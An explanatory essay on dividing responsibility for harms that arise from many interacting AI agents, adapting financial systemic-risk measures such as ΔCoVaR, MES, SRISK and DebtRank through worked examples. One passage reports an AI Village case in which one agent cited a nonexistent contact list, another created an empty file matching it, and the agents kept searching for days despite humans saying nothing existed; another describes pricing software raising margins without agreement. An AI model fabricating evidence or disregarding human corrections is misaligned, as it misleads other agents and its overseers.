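# Attributing responsibility for harms that arise from many interacting AI agents

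## Harm that no single agent causes, and three reasons to divide it up

An AI agent is a running AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails, buying and selling, editing software or operating other programs. When many agents work in the same market, network or company, their interactions can cause harm that none of them would have caused alone. Attribution means dividing that harm, or the risk of it, among the agents or among the people and firms behind them. A regulator may want the division to decide whom to watch, a court to decide who pays, and an engineer to decide which agent to slow down. These decisions require different numbers, and much confusion comes from using a number calculated for one purpose for another.

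An agent is distinct from its base model, the trained model it runs on, which usually comes from one of a few large developers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how software around the model turns it into an agent. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the tools available, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. One design can run in many copies at once, and each running copy counts as an agent with its own context. The operator is whoever deploys the agent. A retailer might operate forty agents on two base models that it did not train.

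Harm is emergent when several agents produce it by interacting and none of them would have produced it alone. In a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Testing either model alone would not have revealed this failure. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and the simulation was simple, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

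*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) says that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", even when one organisation controls every agent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, cites experiments by Erisken and colleagues in which no weighted sum of the individual models' results predicted the behaviour of the group. This finding bears more directly on attribution, because the weights in such a sum would have served as each model's share of responsibility.

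### How interaction does damage

Four mechanisms account for most of the cases in these reports. They deserve separate treatment because each spreads the causes of a harm differently.

Crowding is the simplest case. Several agents draw on a resource that can support any one of them but not all of them. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, the allowance runs out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little. Simulations suggest that language models are prone to this. Hammond and colleagues report that in GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues in which models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, the best of fifteen models sustained the resource in only about 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024,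 and newer ones may well do better, but the incentive to overuse a shared resource remains.

A cascade is a failure that passes from agent to agent along the links between them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment that gives agents from several companies a common chat and file system. Four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list, found nothing, and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and each lost more than eight hours of working time. The error began with o3, but the empty file was more convincing than a chat message, and the error might not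 have lasted four days without it.

Some cascades have no such turning points. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, in a different style each time, and then answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell gradually, from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so no single rewrite was responsible for the loss.

In a common shock, one fault affects many agents at once because they share a component, most often a base model. The agents need not communicate. The harm becomes emergent when someone relied on the agents to fail independently, for instance by having several vote on an answer so that one agent's mistake would not matter. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.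 On a question with three wrong options, two models erring at random would match a third of the time. A vote among agents on different models therefore gives less protection than the number of voters suggests, and a vote among agents on one model presumably gives even less.

In mutual reaction, each agent responds sensibly to what the others do, and the responses reinforce one another. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other's, ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million. That did no harm, but in the crash of 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, amid a burst of high-speed automated trading. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that the trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. This finding involves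 two kinds of responsibility, one for starting a harm and one for making it worse.

Agents that react to one another can also cause harm slowly and without drawing attention. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software in 2017, profit margins rose where stations had only one or two competitors, although the programs had no channel for making agreements. Hammond and colleagues report a 28% rise in markets with two stations, and Reid and colleagues report a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three. Both cite Assad and colleagues. The programs were much simpler than today's agents, but on either figure motorists paid for an increase that no station could have caused alone, since a station that raises its price by itself mostly loses customers.

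Real incidents mix these mechanisms. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in an electricity market. An optimistic forecast prompts several trading agents to buy at once, and other agents see the price rise and buy too. The trade press then reports the rise, and the agents that read the news buy again. The first wave of buying resembles a common shock, while the later buying comes from agents reacting to one another. The list is also incomplete, since the blocked ambulance, where two sound sets of rules happened to be incompatible, fits none of the four mechanisms very well.

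### The same problem in finance

Banks experienced all of these problems in the financial crisis that peaked in 2008. Many held similar mortgage securities, so the fall in American house prices hit them together. Losses at one firm passed to its creditors, most visibly after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September. Firms that sold assets to raise cash pushed prices down, which forced other firms to sell. Many firms also relied on the same markets for short-term loans, which dried up for all of them at once.

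Until then, supervisors had judged a bank mainly by whether its own books showed it could survive a bad stretch. This left out the effects banks have on one another, much as testing agents one at a time leaves out the effects agents have on one another. Afterwards, supervisors wanted to know how much each bank added to systemic risk, meaning the risk that the whole system fails or loses much of its function, partly so that they could demand more capital from the banks that added most. Economists developed a family of measures for this, and because banks publish accounts and have share prices, there is now a record of how those measures behaved.

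Hammond and colleagues recommend learning from the regulation of financial markets. But Darius and colleagues remark that, although the term "systemic risk" comes from finance, the collapse of a financial system has a pattern of interaction that probably occurs nowhere else. If they are right, a formula that ranks banks well may rank agents badly, so each formula has to be justified separately. The arithmetic of dividing up a joint loss carries over without much argument, but its problems start with very small numbers.

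### Three agents and one overloaded service

Agents A, B and C send requests to a service that can handle 70. A sends 50, B sends 30 and C sends 30. That makes 110, which is 40 too many, and each request over the limit costs other people $1,000. The harm is therefore $40,000. For any group of agents,

harm = $1,000 × (the group's requests − 70), or zero if the group sends 70 or fewer.

A and B together send 80 requests and cause $10,000 of harm, as do A and C. B and C together send only 60 and cause none, and no agent causes any by itself. This is crowding in its simplest form, since every quantity is known and no agent behaves badly. It may still be hard to say how much of the $40,000 each agent is responsible for.

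Each of the three agents would have caused no harm on its own, so the natural first approach, holding each agent responsible for the harm it would have caused alone, leaves nobody responsible for any of the $40,000 of harm.

Another approach is to calculate each agent's leave-one-out effect, which is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without that agent. Without A, the remaining 60 requests fit and there is no harm, so A's effect is $40,000. Without B, A and C still cause $10,000 of harm, so B's effect is $30,000, and C's is the same. Each figure is a sensible measure of what one agent's removal would change, but together they add up to $100,000, two and a half times the actual loss. This happens because most of the excess requests depended on the presence of more than one agent, and the method attributes the full harm from those requests to each of those agents.

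A third rule divides the loss in proportion to the requests each agent sent. It assigns $18,182 to A and $10,909 each to B and C, which does add up to the full loss.

| Agent | Requests | Harm if alone | Leave-one-out effect | Share by load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $0 | $40,000 | $18,182 |
| B | 30 | $0 | $30,000 | $10,909 |
| C | 30 | $0 | $30,000 | $10,909 |
| Sum | 110 | $0 | $100,000 | $40,000 |

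Finally, the marginal effect is the change in harm from a very small change in one agent's activity. Removing one request reduces the harm by $1,000 whoever sent it, so A, B and C have the same marginal effect. Multiplying that $1,000 by each agent's requests does not yield shares of the harm either, because the results add up to $110,000, which includes $1,000 for each of the 70 requests that the service could handle.

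Only shares by load add up to the loss, but they don't reflect the fact that the 60 requests from B and C would have hurt nobody without A's. Likewise, A's 50 requests would have hurt nobody without the other two agents' requests. The Shapley value is the best-known attempt to account for both facts. It averages the harm an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have arrived.

One response is not to divide responsibility at all. Reid and colleagues distinguish several reasons why an investigator may fail to find the agent that caused an outcome. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete while the decisive step is hard to pick out. Better record-keeping helps with both. In what they call diffuse causation, however, there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. One can then attribute it only to the participating agents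 as a set. This seems right as a statement about causes, and it describes A, B and C well, since perfect logs would add nothing to the table. But somebody still has to bear the $40,000, and the service will overload again tomorrow. Any decision about either problem will weight the three agents in some proportion, if only by default.

### What each purpose needs

A supervisor who has time to examine only one of the three agents wants to know which could do the most damage over the range of days that might come, and yesterday's loss is only evidence about that. On these loads the supervisor should choose A, since no pair causes harm without it. But suppose B usually sends 30 requests and occasionally sends 90. On a day when it sends 90, B alone would cause $20,000 of harm, and a ranking based on an ordinary day would not reflect that risk. Supervision therefore needs a forecast that gives weight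 to rare, bad combinations. The scores don't need to add up to any particular total, because the supervisor is using them to choose which agent to examine and not to divide a payment.

Liability concerns a loss that has already happened and whose size is, at least in principle, known, so it matters a great deal that the shares add up to that loss. Charging each party its leave-one-out effect would collect $100,000 for a loss of $40,000, and charging each party the harm it would have caused alone would collect nothing. The shares also have to be defensible as fair when the parties dispute them, which a forecast does not. Hammond and colleagues point out that, even before a loss is divided, it may be unclear who, if anyone, is legally responsible for a single agent's conduct when neither its developer nor its user intended the harm or had reason to expect it.

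Throttling means limiting how much or how fast an agent may act while it runs. It should be guided by the marginal effect of acting now, and past blame is nearly irrelevant. While the service is overloaded, stopping any request saves $1,000, so it makes sense to stop the requests that matter least to their senders or that someone can stop fastest. After the first 40, stopping more saves nothing. A controller that went by leave-one-out effects would shut down A, which has the largest. That would end the harm, but it would stop 50 requests when stopping 40 would have been enough. Shutting down B instead would leave $10,000 of harm in place. Unlike shares of a past loss, the marginal effect also changes from moment to moment. One more request costs nothing when 60 are in the queue, but $1,000 when 70 are.

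### Contribution and exposure

All the numbers so far measure contribution, which is how much an agent adds to the system's harm or risk. Exposure is how badly an agent fares when the system is in trouble. Suppose the whole $40,000 falls on the operator of a fourth agent, D, which sends no requests and only uses the results the service publishes. D's contribution is zero and its exposure is $40,000. If A has a second service to fall back on, A has the largest contribution of the four and no exposure.

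The two are easy to confuse in data. An observer who has only a record of which agents failed on which days will find that D fails whenever the service does, and may well conclude that D is the dangerous one. Agents that share a faulty base model create a similar problem, because they fail together even though none of them affected the others. The financial measures divide the same way. Some measure how the system fares when a bank is in distress, while others measure how a bank fares when the system does badly, and a bank can rank high on one kind and low on the other.

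Liability and throttling should depend on contribution. Charging D would make the victim pay, and slowing D would not shorten the queue. A supervisor has more reason to care about exposure, because other agents may depend on D, and D's failure would then spread the harm to them.

### Agents, operators or models

The result also depends on whether one counts agents or operators. Suppose a single operator runs both B and C. The requests are the same, but they now come from two parties, one sending 50 and the other 60. Removing either party would prevent the harm, so each has a leave-one-out effect of $40,000, and A's operator no longer stands out. If the harm is divided by load, the operator of B and C now owes the larger share, $21,818 against $18,182. If it is divided equally, A's operator owes $20,000, up from $13,333 when it was split among three agents.

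Counting by model changes the result again. If A and B run on one base model and C on another, the model behind A and B accounts for 80 requests and causes $10,000 of harm on its own. If all three run on the same model, that model causes the entire $40,000, and the harm is no longer emergent at the level of models. It is also much less clear what removing a model would mean. If the shared model had not existed, the operators might have had to do without agents, in which case its leave-one-out effect is $40,000. More likely, they would have rented another model and sent the same requests, in which case the effect is zero. Zero seems the better answer for a crowded service, because the overload did not depend on which model sent the requests. The full amount could easily be the better answer if the harm came from a flaw peculiar to one model.

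Operators can also game the choice of unit. A's operator could replace A with five agents that send 10 requests each. The load on the service would stay the same, but each of the five would have a leave-one-out effect of only $10,000, so a supervisor who ranks agents by that figure would turn to B and C first. Unlike a new bank, another copy of an agent costs very little to start. Grouping the five under their operator removes the advantage of splitting, provided that someone can tell whose they are.

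Knowing which agent caused a harm does not always reveal which person or firm is answerable for it. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems. The link from agent to person or firm fails, for example, when several parties share the account through which agents act, or when one agent serves many people and nobody records whom each task was for. They regard these as gaps in control that existing identity technology can close, at least inside a single organisation. While these gaps remain, an engineer can still throttle the account, but a court has nobody to whom it can assign a share of responsibility.

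## Measuring how an agent's failures move with the system's

If every agent has a known operator, and someone records the daily losses of each agent and of the whole system, a natural first check is whether an agent's large losses fall on the same days as the system's. Economists based the best-known measures of systemic risk on this kind of comparison, using share prices, which fall when investors learn of or expect losses. Because these measures don't require access to a bank's books, anyone can compute them, but they contain little information about how trouble spreads between banks.

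### Value at risk and expected shortfall

For example, an agent's five worst days out of 100 might cost $12,000, $14,000, $15,000, $19,000 and $40,000, and the next worst $10,000. Its value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level (some authors call this the 95% level) is then $10,000, because it lost more than that on only five days. Its expected shortfall is the average loss on those five days, $20,000. If the worst day had cost $140,000, expected shortfall would have doubled to $40,000, but VaR would have stayed at $10,000.

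Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, prefer expected shortfall for this reason. Before 2008, banks held top-rated mortgage securities whose rare, very large losses lay beyond the VaR threshold, so VaR did not reflect them. The VaR of a group can also exceed the sum of its members' VaRs. If two independent agents each have a 4% chance of losing $1,000 on a given day, each has a VaR of zero at the 5% level. The chance that at least one of them loses is nearly 8%, so the pair has a VaR of $1,000. The expected shortfall of two agents together is never more than the sum of their separate figures.

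Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, concede these points but call them mostly theoretical, because the tail has too few observations for anyone to estimate its shape well. They built their measure on VaR, which regulators already used.

### ΔCoVaR: the system when the firm is in distress

CoVaR is the value at risk of the financial system given the state of one firm. ΔCoVaR is the difference between two such figures:

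ΔCoVaR = (system's VaR when the firm's loss equals the firm's own VaR) − (system's VaR when the firm's loss is at its median)

If the system's VaR is a weekly loss of 3% when a bank has a median week and 7% when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 4 percentage points. Multiplying this by the bank's market value gives a dollar figure that accounts for its size.

Distress here means a loss that is extreme for that firm, rather than a fixed loss such as 10%. A 10% loss might be an ordinary bad week for a risky broker but very rare for a cautious insurer, so conditioning on it could make the insurer look more dangerous merely because the loss is more extreme for that firm. Using each firm's own VaR as the threshold makes distress equally likely for all of them.

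Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate ΔCoVaR mainly by quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of a cloud of points, while a quantile regression at the 95% level fits a line with about 95% of the points below it. To do this for one bank:

1. Compute the bank's VaR and its median loss from its own weekly share returns.
2. Plot the system's loss each week against the bank's loss, and fit the 95% line.
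3. Multiply the slope of the line by the gap between the bank's VaR and its median loss.

If the slope is 0.4, the VaR is 10% and the median loss is zero, ΔCoVaR is again 4 percentage points. Adrian and Brunnermeier used data on 1,823 listed American banks, brokers, insurers and property companies from 1971 to mid-2013, and required at least 260 weeks of returns from each. Even the full 2,209 weeks contain only 22 in the worst 1%. They let the estimates vary over time by adding seven market conditions from the previous week, such as share volatility and changes in interest rates.

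In a shorter piece also titled *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) explain that a measure that follows current prices is low in a boom, while risk is building, and jumps once the crisis has come. Rules based on it would be too lax in the boom and too strict in the crisis. Adrian and Brunnermeier instead predict a "forward" ΔCoVaR from a firm's earlier size, leverage (how much it owes relative to its equity) and reliance on short-term borrowing.

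*On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (Mainik and Schaanning, 2012) compares CoVaR conditioned on a loss exactly equal to VaR with CoVaR conditioned on a loss equal to VaR or worse. When losses are normally distributed, the first version rises with the correlation between firm and system only up to about 0.71, then falls. A firm that moves almost in step with the system can therefore have a lower CoVaR than one less closely linked to it. The second version rises with correlation throughout. Subtracting the median case corrects the first version for normally distributed losses, but Mainik and Schaanning argue that no choice of baseline solves the underlying problem, which is that a loss at the edge of the tail is a poor guide to losses deeper in it.

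If a large bank splits into five identical small ones, each has the same ΔCoVaR as the original in percentage terms, though only a fifth of it in dollars. This matters for agents because operators can copy them easily. Splitting an agent into five copies gives each a smaller leave-one-out effect than the original but the same percentage ΔCoVaR, because when one copy is in distress they all are. Adrian and Brunnermeier want this result, and point to the American savings and loan associations of the late 1980s, none of which threatened the system alone, although together they did. The drawback is that each small member of such a group gets a high score, yet a supervisor who restrained just one of them would change almost nothing.

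### Reversing the direction

Exposure ΔCoVaR is the rise in the firm's VaR when the system goes from its median state to distress. The estimation is the same as for ΔCoVaR, with the firm and the system swapped. Adrian and Brunnermeier illustrate the difference with a venture capital firm, whose returns vary widely for reasons specific to the firm. Its ΔCoVaR is low because its bad weeks usually have nothing to do with the system, but its exposure ΔCoVaR is high because it will probably do badly in a financial crisis.

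Suppose a service that many agents use fails on 10 of 1,000 days. Agent D only reads the service's results, and fails whenever the service does. Agent E seldom fails, but its errors bring the service down on two days. Agent F is erratic and fails on 100 days, including all 10 days when the service fails.

| Agent | Days the agent fails | Days both fail | Service fails, given that the agent does | Agent fails, given that the service does |
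|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| E | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| F | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100% |

E ranks lowest in the last column, which runs in the direction of exposure, even though it was the only agent that did any damage. The column before it, which runs in the direction of ΔCoVaR, is an improvement because E ranks highest, but E is tied with D, which never harmed the service.

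So conditioning on the firm's distress does not establish causation. Adrian and Brunnermeier call ΔCoVaR a firm's contribution to systemic risk "in a noncausal sense" in their shorter account, and warn in the full paper that it picks up exposure to common shocks as well as spillovers from one firm to another. Separating D from E requires other evidence, such as a record of which agent acted on what, or an experiment in which someone stops one of the agents.

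### Marginal expected shortfall

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) also starts from the system's bad days, and is simpler:

MES = the firm's average loss on the days when the system's loss is at or beyond the system's VaR

To estimate a firm's marginal expected shortfall (MES), Acharya and colleagues average its returns over the stock market's worst 5% of days in a year, which is 12 or 13 trading days. For 102 large American financial firms in the year to June 2007, the average was a loss of 1.63%. The same firms lost an average of 2.73% on their own worst 5% of days, because a firm's worst days are often not the market's. The investment bank Bear Stearns, the first major firm to effectively fail, had an MES of 3.15%, the third highest.

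The word "marginal" comes from a calculation that banks used to divide risk among their trading desks. The system's return is the weighted average of its members' returns, so the system's expected shortfall is the weighted average of their MES. If two firms of equal size lose on average 2% and 6% on the market's bad days, the system's expected shortfall is 4%, of which one firm accounts for 1 point and the other for 3. MES is the rate at which the system's expected shortfall grows as the firm's weight in it grows. The calculation holds every firm's returns fixed, including those of the firm that grows, so it leaves out any effect that firms have on one another. MES therefore doesn't measure how much of the system's loss a firm caused, since a firm may account for 3 of the 4 points only because others damaged it.

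The bad days are also only moderately bad. Acharya and colleagues say that every year has a worst 5% of days, but a real crisis comes at most once or twice a decade. To estimate crisis losses, they scale up the losses on moderately bad days by a factor derived from extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare large events. If crisis days are a hundred times rarer and the frequency of losses falls with the cube of their size, the factor is about 4.6. Scaling misses costs that arise only in a crisis, such as those of a bank coming close to collapse, because the earlier data don't include them.

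### SRISK: the shortfall of capital in a crisis

A 50% fall in share price is survivable for a firm with few debts and may be fatal for a firm with many. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, therefore combine the firm's expected loss in a crisis with its balance sheet. They start from the capital a firm ought to hold, a fraction k of its assets, and subtract the equity it would have left:

SRISK = k × liabilities − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected equity loss in a crisis)

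The formula uses the book value of liabilities and the market value of equity, and assumes that the firm cannot renegotiate its debts during the crisis. Brownlees and Engle set k at 8%, which is close to the level they found at well-managed large banks in normal times. They define a crisis as a stock market fall of more than 10% within a month.

A bank with liabilities of 900 and equity of 100 that expects to lose 50% of its equity in a crisis has an SRISK of 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 50 = 72 − 46 = 26. After the loss, it would have equity of 50 and assets of 950. It would need equity equal to 8% of those assets, or 76, so it would be 26 short. If its liabilities were 400 instead, the result would be 32 − 46 = −14, a surplus, which counts as zero. Brownlees and Engle leave surpluses out of the total for the system because spare capital at one firm is unlikely to reach another in a crisis.

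The hard part is the expected loss. Brownlees and Engle obtain it by simulation:

1. From daily returns, fit a model in which the volatility of the firm and of the market changes over time, rising more after falls than after gains, and in which the correlation between them changes too.
2. Collect the daily surprises that this model did not predict.
3. Draw from those surprises at random to build many possible paths for the next month.
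4. Keep the paths on which the market falls by more than 10%, and average the firm's loss over them.

V-Lab, a site run by New York University's Stern School of Business, updates such figures weekly for large financial firms around the world, using only public information. It uses a harsher scenario, in which the market falls 40% over six months. One version simulates the six months, and another skips the simulation and estimates the loss from the firm's beta, the percentage by which its shares tend to move when the market moves by 1%. In the second version, the 50% loss in the example corresponds to a beta of about 1.36.

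Migueis and Jiron (2020), in *SRISKv2*, a note from economists at the Federal Reserve, object that SRISK averages a bank's possible results before setting a negative result to zero, which can hide a possible shortfall. Suppose the bank with liabilities of 400 will lose either 20% or 80% of its equity in a crisis, with equal chances. It has a surplus of 41.6 in the mild case and a shortfall of 13.6 in the severe case. These average to −14, so SRISK is zero. Yet there is an even chance that the bank will need 13.6, and nobody will collect the surplus from the mild case to offset it. Migueis and Jiron recommend setting negative results to zero in each case before averaging, which gives 6.8.

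The difference can be large for real banks. Using a scenario similar to the 40% one, a 20% market fall over 120 days, Migueis and Jiron calculated that JPMorgan Chase's SRISK was zero for much of the time between summer 2005 and summer 2007. Their corrected figure was between $10 billion and $20 billion, and the bank later received $25 billion from the government. I would not read much into how close those amounts are, but a score of zero was plainly uninformative.

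MES and SRISK measure exposure, meaning how a firm does when the system does badly. Their creators also use them to rank how much each firm contributes to a crisis. They argue that when one bank runs short of capital in good times, a stronger rival can take over its business, but when all banks run short at once, none can, so lending falls sharply and the wider economy suffers. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, that damage grows with the total shortfall, so each bank's expected shortfall in a crisis also measures how much of the damage it causes. This inference from exposure to contribution rests on the model, not on the data, and Brownlees and Engle write that they make no assumptions "about the direction of causality". The inference often fails for agents, as when D stops working during an overload without making the overload worse.

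### When the measures reduce to beta and value at risk

Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, derived these measures within one model of returns. Volatility and correlation may change from day to day, but at any moment the correlation captures the whole connection between the firm and the market. The firm's return, measured from its average, is then beta times the market's return plus a remainder that is independent of the market. On the market's worst days the remainder averages out to zero, which leaves

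MES = beta × the market's expected shortfall

The market's expected shortfall is the same for every firm, so ranking firms by MES gives the same order as ranking them by beta, which investors have used for decades.

For ΔCoVaR they obtain

ΔCoVaR = slope of the market's return on the firm's return × (the firm's VaR − its median loss)

If returns are also symmetric around zero, the median is zero and ΔCoVaR is proportional to the firm's own VaR, with a slope that differs from firm to firm. Ranking firms by ΔCoVaR may therefore give a different order from ranking them by VaR, but for any one firm with a stable slope, the two measures rise and fall together. The basic quantile regression has this property by construction, since it calculates ΔCoVaR by multiplying a fixed slope by the gap between VaR and the median.

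The two slopes run in opposite directions, so the measures respond differently to a change in a firm's volatility. Suppose returns follow a bell curve, the market's daily volatility is 1%, and a firm has a volatility of 2% and a correlation of 0.5 with the market. Its beta is 1, its MES at the 5% level is about 2.1% and its ΔCoVaR is about 0.8%. If the firm's volatility doubles and the correlation stays the same, beta and MES double. The firm's VaR also doubles, but the slope of the market on the firm halves, so ΔCoVaR doesn't change. Acharya and colleagues count this against ΔCoVaR, because it doesn't distinguish a low-volatility firm from a high-volatility one with the same correlation.

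Real returns need not satisfy the assumptions, so Benoit and colleagues checked them on 94 large American financial firms from 2000 to 2010. For the 61 that traded throughout, a regression of average MES on average beta had a slope of 0.0248, close to the market's expected shortfall of 0.0252. Differences in beta explained 95% of the variation in MES between firms. For Bank of America, ΔCoVaR and VaR followed almost the same curve over time. MES, SRISK and ΔCoVaR still often gave different rankings of the firms.

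These measures add little to beta and VaR if ordinary correlation captures how an agent and its system move together. If it doesn't, which is probably more common for agents, they could add a lot, but only with enough data from the tail. For example, a service that can handle 70 requests shows no sign of strain at 50 or 65, so records from quiet days can't be used to predict the effect of one more busy agent.

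### What a supervisor of AI agents would need

ΔCoVaR, its exposure version and MES each require a loss series for every agent, a loss series for the system, and enough bad days in the data to estimate from. SRISK also requires a stand-in for capital.

| Input | Banks | Agents of one operator | Agents of many operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of each member | Daily share prices | Operator can build it from logs | No common record |
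| Loss of the system | Share index | Operator can build it after defining the system | No agreed definition or series |
| Bad days | Few, over decades | Few, but tests can add some | Few, scattered across private records |
| Capital | Equity, debts and a required ratio | Partial stand-ins only | Partial stand-ins only |

A share price is a convenient loss series because it is public, measured in money and available every day, and it includes losses that investors expect but that have not yet happened. Agents have no such price. Their logs may record errors, delays and spending, but somebody has to decide how large a loss each failed task represents. Hours of wasted work might be a suitable measure for a case like the fruitless search in the AI Village.

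The result also depends on whose losses the series records. A bank that helps to cause a crisis usually loses money in it, but the petrol stations whose pricing software raised margins gained at motorists' expense. If the supervisor measured each program's losses by its owner's, the programs would do best on the motorists' worst days, MES would be negative, and the programs behind the harm would appear the safest in the market. An agent's series would have to record its failures or harmful acts, regardless of who is harmed.

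The ΔCoVaR formula would also not work for many agents, because they fail too rarely. Agent E failed on 2 days in 1,000, so its VaR is zero at both the 5% and 1% levels. Its median loss is also zero, so there is no gap between the two and its ΔCoVaR is zero, although it twice brought down the service. Conditioning on "VaR or worse" does not help, because every day has a loss of zero or more. The supervisor could condition on the failure itself, as in the table of days above, but would then lose the comparability that banks get from being measured at equally likely levels of distress.

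Measuring the system's losses over time requires defining the system. Within one company, the measure might be the daily cost of all failed or delayed work on a shared platform. Across an economy, the system has no obvious boundary, and operators' accounts would not record harm to outsiders. Adrian and Brunnermeier define the system as the portfolio of all financial institutions, including the firm being measured. Including that firm matters little among many hundreds, but in a system of forty agents, a large agent's losses would correlate with the total partly because they are part of it. Subtracting each agent's own loss from the total before comparing the two would remove this overlap.

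Bad periods are the scarcest data these measures need. The minimum of 260 weeks is five years, and contains 13 weeks in the worst 5% and two or three in the worst 1%. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024) recalculated all four measures on American data going back to the 1920s, using ten years of weekly returns at a time and, for the period since 1959, at least three years. Few agents run unchanged for three years, because developers replace base models within months. An agent on a new model may fail in quite different ways, so its old record may no longer apply.

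Agents act much faster than banks, so 260 hourly observations take less than eleven days to collect. But an overload that lasts six hours produces six bad observations from only one event. A more promising approach, which bank supervisors can't use, is for the operator to copy its agents into a test environment, cut off a service or feed in false data, and produce as many bad days as it likes. The estimates would then depend on how closely the test resembles real use, which is easier to judge inside one company than across a market.

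Capital has no good equivalent for operators of AI agents. A bank's equity absorbs losses before they reach anyone else. An operator's equity or liability insurance can pay for harm afterwards, and spare capacity or staff who can take over the work can prevent some of it. These are measured in different units, and no established ratio, comparable to the 8% for banks, fixes how much of any of them is enough. Listed operators publish balance sheets, so someone could calculate SRISK for them today. But an operator with few debts would score zero however much damage its agents might do, and Brownlees and Engle caution that it is less clear how a capital shortfall at a non-financial firm would harm the whole economy.

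## Tracing harm through links between agents and through shared models

A record of failures could not distinguish agent D, which only read a service's results, from agent E, which brought the service down. A map of the dependencies between them can, because D has no link through which it could harm the service. Economists have built several models that trace losses from one bank to the next through the links between them, which are mostly loans. Such maps work less well when the harm comes from something all the agents share, such as a base model.

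### Following a loss through debts

Much of this work builds on a 2001 model by Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe, which *Mapping Systemic Risk* credits with laying down the framework for studying loans between banks. The model deals with a circular problem, which is that what each bank can pay depends on what other banks pay it. A bank that can cover its debts pays them in full. A bank that cannot pays out everything it has, and its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims. For each bank,

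payment = the smaller of (what it owes) and (its own funds + what other banks pay it)

To solve this for all banks at once, we first assume that every bank pays in full. We then identify the banks that could not, recalculate with those banks paying only what they have, and repeat until no more banks default.

Suppose bank X owes 100 to bank Y, and Y owes 90 to bank Z. X has only 60, and Y has 20 of its own. X pays its 60 to Y. Y then has 80 and pays all of it to Z, which loses 10. If X had paid in full, Y would have had 120, paid Z the full 90 and kept 30. X's shortfall of 40 therefore cost Y's owners 30 and Z 10. The full loss of 40 traces back to X, although Z would have lost nothing if Y had held another 10 in cash.

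In the basic model, a default only redistributes a loss, so the losses of Y and Z add up to exactly X's shortfall. When an AI agent's mistake spreads to other agents, however, the total loss can grow. For example, a fifth agent could have joined the fruitless search in the AI Village and lost as much time as each of the other four, without saving them any.

### DebtRank

Z loses nothing in this example until Y has used up its own capital. In practice, a loan to a weakened bank is worth less even while the bank keeps paying. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, proposed a measure that passes distress along from the first loss. *DebtRank-transparency* (2013) gives the weight of the link from one bank to another as the second bank's loan to the first, divided by the second bank's capital, up to a maximum of 1. A weight of 0.6 means that the first bank's failure would wipe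 out 60% of the second bank's capital. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Set the distress of the failing bank to 1 and that of every other bank to 0.
2. For each bank whose distress has just risen, multiply the rise by the weight of each link to a creditor, and add the result to that creditor's distress, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Repeat until distress stops rising.
4. Multiply each bank's final distress by its share of the system's economic value, and add up the results, leaving out the initial failure.

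For agents, a weight could represent the fraction of useful work that one agent loses when another fails. In a new example, agent A collects data, B summarises it, and C writes reports from A's data and B's summaries. B depends on A with weight 0.6, while C depends on A with weight 0.3 and on B with weight 0.5. Each agent accounts for a third of the system's value.

If A fails, B loses 0.6 and C loses 0.3 directly. B's loss then causes C to lose another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.6. A's score is (0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.4.

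| First to fail | A's distress | B's distress | C's distress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column scores each agent's contribution, and the columns before it show its exposure, which is how much it loses when another agent fails. Depending on which agent fails, C loses 0.6 or 0.5, B loses 0.6 or nothing, and A loses nothing. C is the most exposed agent, but its contribution score is zero.

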